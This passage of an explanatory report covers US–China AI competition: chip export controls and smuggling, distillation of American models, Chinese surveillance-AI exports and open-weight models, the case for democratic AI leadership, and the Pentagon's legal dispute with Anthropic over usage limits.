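The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money, which often comes through "guidance funds" that mix public and private capital. The government set up a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about US$47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (US$8 billion) in 2025. The two funds, which will invest over many years, total a little over half of what the four companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone. Local governments add subsidies, cheap land and cheap power, and nobody has a reliable total. Even a generous guess would leave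 China's spending well behind. The chip fund suggests that Beijing, like everyone else, sees chips as the bottleneck.

Open publication has helped China more than one would expect from its budgets. When a company publishes its methods and model weights, its rivals can build on them. Asia Times (2026) describes two techniques that Chinese developers have used to save compute. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, and a model with "sparse attention" compares each piece only with the most relevant others. American companies can copy published improvements too, so openness does more to help China keep up than to help it get ahead.

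### Export controls and the ways around them

Export controls are meant to keep China short of compute. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China chips above a certain level of performance. The US government has also restricted exports of the machines that make them. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines, has been unable to sell them to China since 2019. A developer with fewer good chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. But the chips it already has keep working for years, so the effect builds slowly.

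Many chips reach China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips were reaching China through universities and through dealers in Southeast Asia.

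Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes one alleged scheme. An American official visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and the ones it showed the official were dummies with stickers peeled from the real servers.

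Until recently, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute in 2026 and smuggling another 22%. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

Washington has relaxed some of the rules itself. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the ban in July in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip (Alleyne, 2025, *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China*). In December Trump offered China the more powerful H200, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy (*Revision to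 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. But by May 2026 Nvidia had reportedly shipped none, because Beijing restricted purchases, according to CSIS. China also banned imports of some other Nvidia chips (Semafor, *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*).

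On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close the rental loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence if they have reason to know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites.

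Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. This exemption will be difficult to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced models.

The summit changed none of this. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia might be able to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China's foreign ministry had already accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures" in response.

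The rule shows early signs of working. Mint reports that Damac, a data-centre company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months. But some operators may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers. Washington had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and planned 20 by the end of 2026.

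### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's compute. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Chinese developers can use distillation to get the kind of post-training data that surveillance can't provide.

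The Trump administration treats distilling American models as theft. On 21 July 2026, Bessent said it was finding evidence that Chinese developers had built their models on American ones, and that Washington did not condone the theft of intellectual property. Three large American developers have reported distillation attacks, according to CSIS. Moonshot faces American accusations of both distillation and using restricted chips abroad.

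China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, argued that American companies were panicking because Chinese models had become good enough to compete with theirs.

Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. The American companies can see the suspicious accounts, but they have a commercial reason to blame copying for their rivals' success. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and an American company, CTGT, distilled a model from DeepSeek's. The dispute is about permission and scale. Many American developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, while DeepSeek gives its weights away.

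American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much is due to these defences and how much to the new chip rule. In any case, distillation works best for catching up, since a developer in the lead has no stronger model to copy.

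### What China is racing for

Being a few months behind matters a great deal if China wants to build the most powerful AI first, and much less if it mainly wants to put AI to use. China's official plans emphasise use. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI in industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

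Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model". Zhu expects companies that install AI in factories to make more money than those that build models, because a factory owner can see the profit from each stoppage that AI prevents. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers, too, care more about such uses than about a single race to AGI.

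Beijing's restrictions on purchases of American H200 chips support this reading. A government that expected the most powerful AI to decide everything within two years would probably take every H200 it could get. Restricting purchases makes sense if Beijing is planning for a long competition and wants Huawei to have customers.

But Chinese companies do not all share those priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, as Chan acknowledges, and Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle the chips they need for frontier models, which Beijing has not stopped. Chan also attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to its shortage of compute and capital. Companies that can't afford to train the largest models have good reason to play down their importance.

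Surveillance explains more of China's place in the AI race if the race is about using AI. Chinese police bought facial recognition early and spent heavily on it, and they are now testing language models, so surveillance explains a good deal of China's strength in AI for security. It explains much less about factories, where companies buy AI to save money.

China's choices would be easier to interpret if it had plenty of chips. If Huawei's production grows as planned, Beijing will have to choose between putting most of the new chips into a few very large training runs and spreading them among the companies that serve factories, hospitals and government offices.

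## How Chinese surveillance technology and open models spread abroad

China's strength in AI for security also shows in its exports. Chinese companies sell foreign governments "safe city" systems, in which street cameras send video to a police control room and software picks out faces, number plates or crowds. More recently, Chinese developers have released open-weight language models, which anyone can download and change. These models could have quite different political effects from safe city systems, because they are general tools rather than police equipment.

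### Why a large home market helps exporters

Companies tend to export what their own country buys in large amounts, which economists call the home-market effect. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing facial recognition software. If ten domestic police departments buy it, each covers $1 million of that cost, but if 100 buy it, each covers only $100,000. The company also learns from the complaints of 100 customers. By the time a foreign police force asks for a quote, the product is better and domestic sales have covered most of the development cost.

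*AI-tocracy* suggests that home demand helped Chinese firms export surveillance AI, and that much of this demand came from the government's wish for political control. Beraja and colleagues had already found that suppliers became more likely to export after winning a police contract, though very few exported anything. But they also point out that Chinese AI firms receive generous subsidies, which could make their products cheaper abroad whatever the police buy at home. Their trade data can't separate the effect of subsidies from that of home demand.

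### Counting the deals

No customs office records sales of surveillance AI, so *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* relies on a list of deals that its economists compiled. They started with the bibliography of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in which 313 of the 1,300 sources described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in the report, and of others from a financial database that lists 2,878 surveillance-AI firms. A program extracted the details of each deal and a person checked them.

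The April 2025 version of the study covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, only about 15% of the total, compared with 215 for the United States. Its lead was clearer in the number of countries it sold to. Of the 100 largest economies, 83 bought from China and 57 from the United States. China also made the most "smart city" deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

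Most of this information comes from announcements, so the list leaves out sales that companies kept quiet. American companies might be less willing than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators. The economists did find an American press release about a sale to Kuwait, and they got similar results when they left out American exports. But leaving out American exports doesn't correct the bias if European companies also avoid announcing such sales.

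### How China compares with other exporters

A country that exports a lot of everything will export a lot of surveillance AI. To find out whether China does unusually well in this field, the economists compared it with 16 categories of other advanced products, using this equation:

Trade(i,j,s) = β₀ + β₁·China(i) + β₂·AI(s) + β₃·China(i)×AI(s) + controls

Trade(i,j,s) equals 1 if country i sells technology s to country j, and 0 otherwise. China(i) equals 1 when the exporter is China, and AI(s) equals 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient β₁ shows whether China is more likely than other exporters to sell the other advanced products, and β₂ shows how much rarer sales of surveillance AI are than sales of those products among other exporters. β₃, the most important coefficient, measures China's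 extra advantage in surveillance AI.

The estimates were −0.03 and −0.36 for the other products and 0.47 for surveillance AI. After accounting for size and distance, China was thus about as likely as other exporters to sell the other products to a given country, but it had an advantage of 47 percentage points in surveillance AI. The United States had the second-largest advantage, more than 10 points lower.

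The comparison is less precise than these numbers make it look. The data on AI sales come from announcements and the data on other sales come from United Nations trade statistics, so they may have different gaps. The 16 categories also match "frontier" technology only loosely, since one of them covers steam turbines.

### Who buys from China

The economists divided the buyers using Polity scores, which rate countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). They counted countries below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. From their averages, one can work out where each group bought its surveillance AI:

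| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Autocracies and weak democracies made about a quarter of their deals with China, but nearly two-thirds with countries other than China and the United States. Mature democracies made 9% of their deals with China.

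The table also shows that mature democracies made more than twice as many deals. The economists say that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is true only relative to their other imports. After accounting for size and distance, these countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced products from a given exporter, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

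The evidence about China's own customers is stronger. Compared with its sales of other advanced products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The economists found no such difference for the United States or for any of China's other advanced products.

Neither Chinese foreign aid nor American restraint explains this pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced limits on such sales, but China's sales already leaned towards less democratic countries, by about 17 points, before the first of those announcements in 2018. The 17-point estimate is less certain because it leaves out more than half of the deals.

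### Unrest, elections and Chinese technology

Inside China, local police buy more facial recognition after unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether foreign governments do something similar. They compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, and found that one standard deviation more unrest raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance-AI deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. This result is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the test, and just passes the 5% level when they allow for each country's own trend.

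Several comparisons suggest that the buyers wanted tools of control. In years of unrest, these countries also imported more Chinese weapons, but they did not import more of the other advanced products or receive more Chinese infrastructure investment. Their purchases of American surveillance AI did not rise, and mature democracies did not buy more from China when they had unrest.

However, the data are yearly, so a contract signed in February counts as a purchase in a year of unrest even if protests broke out in October, too late to have caused it. The study also has nothing like the weather instrument that the economists used for Chinese cities, so an election or a recession could have led to both the protests and the purchase.

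The economists then looked at elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies, using an index of whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors were present. Between the mid-2000s and about 2020, the index fell by 0.56 more in countries that bought one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. That is a large decline, since the index's standard deviation among these countries was only 0.6.

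American surveillance AI had much the same association, with a decline of 0.67 for purchases made during unrest, although this estimate is much less precise. Mature democracies that bought from China saw no such decline. The economists conclude that the software probably didn't cause the decline. Governments that were tightening their control seem to have weakened elections and bought surveillance AI as part of the same effort.

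Only 1 of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese AI than the median during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. This is weak evidence that the purchases hinder democratization, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in nine even if they made no difference.

### What a sale reveals

The economists count deals, which may range from software for one office to cameras for a whole capital. They know the value of only about 5% of them. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others, but nobody can tell which buyers got more for their money without knowing how many cameras or licences they received. The list also includes sales to private companies, which may have nothing to do with the police.

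Laos shows how little a sale can reveal about how police use surveillance cameras or whether the cameras reduce crime. The list includes a 2015 deal that Huawei described in a case study called "Safe City Service Brings the Future to Laos". The economists' count of unrest includes a report that Laotian police arrested eight activists who were planning to protest against land grabs and dams, and later released six of them. The police may have found the activists through Huawei's cameras or through an informant. Huawei's case study also can't replace an independent test of whether the cameras reduced crime. Medellín, where the authorities placed cameras almost at random, shows that such a test is possible. A government buying a safe city system could run a similar test by installing the cameras in stages, in an order chosen by lottery.

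Some direct evidence of repressive use comes from a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Beraja and colleagues, that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied the allegation. If the report is right, the technicians' help may have mattered more than any software, and a list of AI deals would not include that help.

### Exporting authoritarianism, or selling to anyone who pays

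Some people conclude from this evidence that China is exporting its political system. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman come close to this view in *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, where they argue that China's trade with the developing world has done the opposite of what Western advocates of free trade hoped. In the study itself, they write only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. The timing of the purchases and the arms imports support this reading, as does the history of the products, many of which Chinese firms developed for police worried about unrest.

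The alternative explanation is that governments want policing tools and buy them from whoever offers a good product at a good price. China's surveillance-AI deals are split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries, which would be odd for a campaign to spread autocracy. Beraja and colleagues also found that countries with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy from China, as one would expect if they couldn't make the product themselves. Companies from many other countries sell these tools too. The German company Bosch supplied security systems for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli firm helped Brazil's federal police seize millions in assets from drug smugglers.

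The two readings are partly compatible. A Chinese salesperson may care only about the commission, while the president who signs the contract wants to watch the opposition. In that case, Beijing's intentions matter less than how the buyer uses the system. The best test of whether the Chinese government is trying to export a model of government is whether it subsidises sales to autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but the economists have no data on this. Records of export loans and losing bids would help.

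If buyers' intentions are the main problem, blocking Chinese companies would send some autocrats to other sellers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare the harm from surveillance AI to pollution, because people who are neither buyers nor sellers lose civil liberties. They want rules that target harmful uses and allow useful ones. Such rules could copy existing controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but they would need to cover German, Israeli and American sellers as well as Chinese ones.

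### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models spread without any deal. A university in Nairobi can download one without a salesperson, ministry or customs office knowing, so the spread of these models is very hard to measure.

China Media Group (2026), a state broadcaster, reported in July that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, the most for any country. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and developers often fetch several versions to compare them. They can also understate use, because a company might download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Hosting companies' records of how much text each model processes would be a better measure of use, although they would miss models that run on private servers.

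An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc kêu gọi lập luật chơi AI toàn cầu* (2026) attributes the appeal of Chinese open models in poorer countries to their low cost and the freedom to customise them, in contrast to expensive American models that customers can't modify. Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI* adds that Chinese companies promote the option of installing the models on customers' own equipment.

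A government that runs a Chinese open model on its own servers gains a lot of control that users of the Chinese company's app don't have. Its citizens' questions stay on those servers, and the developer can't raise the price, change the model or switch it off. The government can also retrain the model on local languages and laws. It avoids the filters in the developer's service, but not the censorship built into the model.

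The same freedom helps a repressive government. It can train the model to praise its own president and flag critical posts, and neither Beijing nor the developer can stop it. This is also true of American open-weight models. The buyer of a safe city system usually depends on the supplier for repairs and updates, which gives the supplier some influence over how the police use the system. The developer of an open-weight model has almost no such influence once the model has been downloaded.

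Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory just to load, or at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. Many poorer countries lack data centres and have trouble getting advanced chips, as Mediafax points out. Their ministries will often have to choose a much smaller model or rent a large one from a foreign company. Renting gives up some of the independence that made an open model attractive.

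### The Shanghai agreement

China's government is trying to turn this interest into lasting ties. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, the members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

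Chinese commentators also talk about AI partnerships with 28 nations, a figure that Asia Times repeats. *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was one of 29 signatories, so the figure probably refers to the other members of WAICO and not to 28 separate agreements. WAICO's published aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and they don't mention surveillance.

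The World AI Cooperation Organization's members include democracies such as Brazil and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Indonesia hopes that membership will attract investment in its technology industries, according to Mediafax, which also expects the organisation to give Beijing a permanent platform for influencing technical standards. If members wrote their standards around Chinese products, other companies would find it harder to compete in those countries, even without any political conditions.

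Xi's specific promises were modest. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) lists 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. If all of them went to the other 28 members, each would get about 36 a year. China will also set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups, such as the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system. According to China Media Group, an official action plan released at the conference also includes access to computing infrastructure. Most members would benefit more from that than from seminars, but China itself is short of AI chips.

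### The American export programme

The United States is competing for the same customers. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. A "pre-set" consortium of companies must supply five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, such as software for hospitals. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), Chinese companies may not join a consortium, and its package must not contain Chinese technology in any key layer. The package may include an open-weight model, but the consortium member that adapts it must be at least 51% American-owned.

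The department received 78 applications and on 16 November 2026 chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. The consortia can get faster export licence reviews, access to federal financing and help from American diplomats. But The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that selection doesn't come with a contract, so the companies still have to find buyers. On 30 November the department was due to open applications for groups formed around a single deal, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

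Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the government will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme's rules offer some protection against this. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, applicants must name a target market and their foreign competitors there, and they have a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. It will not be clear whether the programme changes such decisions until buyers sign contracts, and even then someone will have to ask what they would have bought without it.

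The selection criteria that Mondaq lists cover national security, cybersecurity and how buyers will use the technology, but not human rights or whether the buyer is a democracy. In a separate agreement in November, the United States cleared the way for Qatar, a monarchy, to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Buying American technology therefore doesn't mean that a government will use AI democratically, just as downloading a Chinese model doesn't mean that it will copy Chinese policing.

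Washington is also restricting some of the countries it hopes to win over. Its new licence requirement for advanced American chips covers Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as those companies meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian company that wants to run Kimi K3 in its own data centre may have to wait for a licence to buy the chips. An American cloud company can install the same chips in Jakarta without a licence and rent them out. Indonesians could still run a Chinese model on the rented chips, but not as part of a package that the American government promotes.

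## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

The American export programme doesn't require its customers to be democracies, but it does assume that the world is better off buying AI from the United States than from China. Behind policies like this is a broader argument that democracies should lead in AI. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a country great military and economic power.
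2. The leading country's political system affects how it uses that power.
3. Democracies restrain their use of AI better than autocracies do.
4. Democracies can keep a lead by acceptable means.

A lead in AI could affect the rest of the world in several ways, most directly through deterrence. If AI makes a country's drones and network defences much better than a rival's, the rival will expect to lose a war and is less likely to start one. The leader can also offer its best AI to other countries in exchange for their support. Its companies can shape technical standards, since other firms have to make products that work with whatever most customers already use. Finally, its developers decide how their models answer political questions, which affects users everywhere.

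Only deterrence and bargaining depend much on having the best models. Standards and values spread through the models people use, and many people choose cheap ones. The United States could therefore keep building the best models and still lose influence over how most of the world uses AI.

### Who makes the argument

An early official version of this argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and treated China's use of AI against its own people as a sign of what Chinese leadership in the field might mean. The commission wanted the United States to work with other democracies. The report also has a chapter on protecting privacy and civil rights when American security agencies use AI.

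In July 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote in an essay quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024). He predicted that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would force American companies to hand over user data. He called for better security, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

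Altman's full essay, *Who will control the future of AI?*, is less confrontational than that line suggests. It also calls for a continuing dialogue with China and a role for poorer countries. Altman suggests a fund that countries could use to build computing capacity if they commit to "democratic AI protocols".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic developed the argument furthest in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The essay proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same deal. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself,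 since it improves propaganda and surveillance.

The goal of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the United States, rather than a lead for democracies as a group. The plan aims to get allies to buy American AI and adopt matching export controls. A French or Japanese voter who accepts the argument for democratic leadership therefore has no particular reason to accept this plan, especially if it leaves French and Japanese companies dependent on American ones.

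Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) paid more attention to the dangers within democracies. It ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying potential abuser of powerful AI, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but is less categorical about autonomous weapons because democracies may need them.

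Altman and Amodei run companies that would gain from much of what they propose. OpenAI needs data centres and power plants. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* says Altman's essay hints that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The chip controls that Amodei supports hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Critics cited by The Decoder accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Others point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. Michael Froman told Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing".

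Anthropic's position has sometimes cost it revenue. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Motives don't determine whether the premises are true, but they are a good reason to check the premises against evidence that AI companies didn't supply.

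### How much power a lead gives

Many people doubt that a lead of a few months is worth much. Armed forces take years to design, buy and learn to use new weapons. If China has an equally good model six months after the United States, both countries may still be writing the specifications for a new drone.

Amodei replies that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so the leader could widen its lead. If the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research, it will do as much research as used to take a year before the follower has equally good AI. The follower would still be six months behind, but the gap in ability would have doubled. This could make a short lead decisive if research kept accelerating. But the follower may be able to shorten the delay through distillation or theft, and so far the gap between Chinese and American models has both grown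 and shrunk.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt, since a country that can destroy its attacker's cities is hard to conquer. Amodei worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment to retaliate. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

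Another of his replies supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. When critics say that drones can stop drones and that cyber defence will improve along with cyberattacks, he answers that a country can only defend itself this way if its AI is about as good as the attacker's. This is a strong reason for democracies not to fall far behind, but it is a reason for them to be far ahead only if small leads tend to become large ones, making a balance unstable.

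### Whether the leader's political system matters

Today's autocracies need many people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, cheat or do the job badly, as some officials in Xinjiang and many Chinese informants have done. Amodei fears that AI could replace such people. Software that reads every message could list a government's critics without neighbours reporting them, and autonomous drones would fire on a crowd when soldiers might hesitate. On this view, the most advanced AI would make repression more effective than today's AI can, so it would matter greatly who had it first.

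However, the Chinese government can use AI against its own people without leading the world in it. Much of its surveillance has run on simple rules and linked records, and Chinese companies' current models are good enough to read and sort messages. An American lead would do little for a petitioner on a police watch list in Jiangsu. Amodei recognises that even if no bloc could overpower the others, each could still repress its own population.

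A lead therefore protects people in democracies much more directly than people in autocracies. To help people in autocracies, the coalition would have to use its lead against their governments. In 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies would provide AI services that autocracies couldn't block, including one that would advise dissidents based on how people have brought down dictators. In 2026 he also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. Nobody knows whether either approach would work, and he warned that victory was not assured.

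A democracy's political system also doesn't determine how it treats foreigners. Democratic governments are most restrained when their own citizens would be harmed. They may still sell AI to a monarchy or help an allied government spy on its opposition, because the people affected can't vote against them.

### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies also use surveillance heavily, and on average they make more deals to import surveillance AI than less democratic countries do. Democracies should differ in what the law lets the police do with the technology and in whether citizens can object.

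Those limits have sometimes failed for years. The US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. This is evidence that a democracy can correct itself, but also that it may need a leak to start.

AI could also make existing law less protective. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, but Amodei pointed out in his statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant. Such records used to be too scattered to reveal much about most people, but AI can automatically combine them into a profile of every person in the country. In his January essay, Amodei added that it would probably be constitutional for the government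 to record everything people say to each other on the street, and that AI could transcribe it all and work out who is disloyal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over this issue. Both sides accept most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

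In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two covering surveillance and AI-controlled weapons. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was more about who decides how Claude can be used than about a planned surveillance programme.

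On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

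The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but by then neither side disputed that no such access existed. The Pentagon can still choose other suppliers, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* explains. It had completed about two-thirds of its switch to them by June.

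But on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, one of the two majority judges had called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin, by contrast, had reasoned that because all such models are black boxes, Claude was no riskier than the others.

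On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, for reasons reported in Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts.

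People who want AI under democratic control disagree about Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on, because voters elected the president and not Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, side with Anthropic. In a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warn that the appeals ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour, and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

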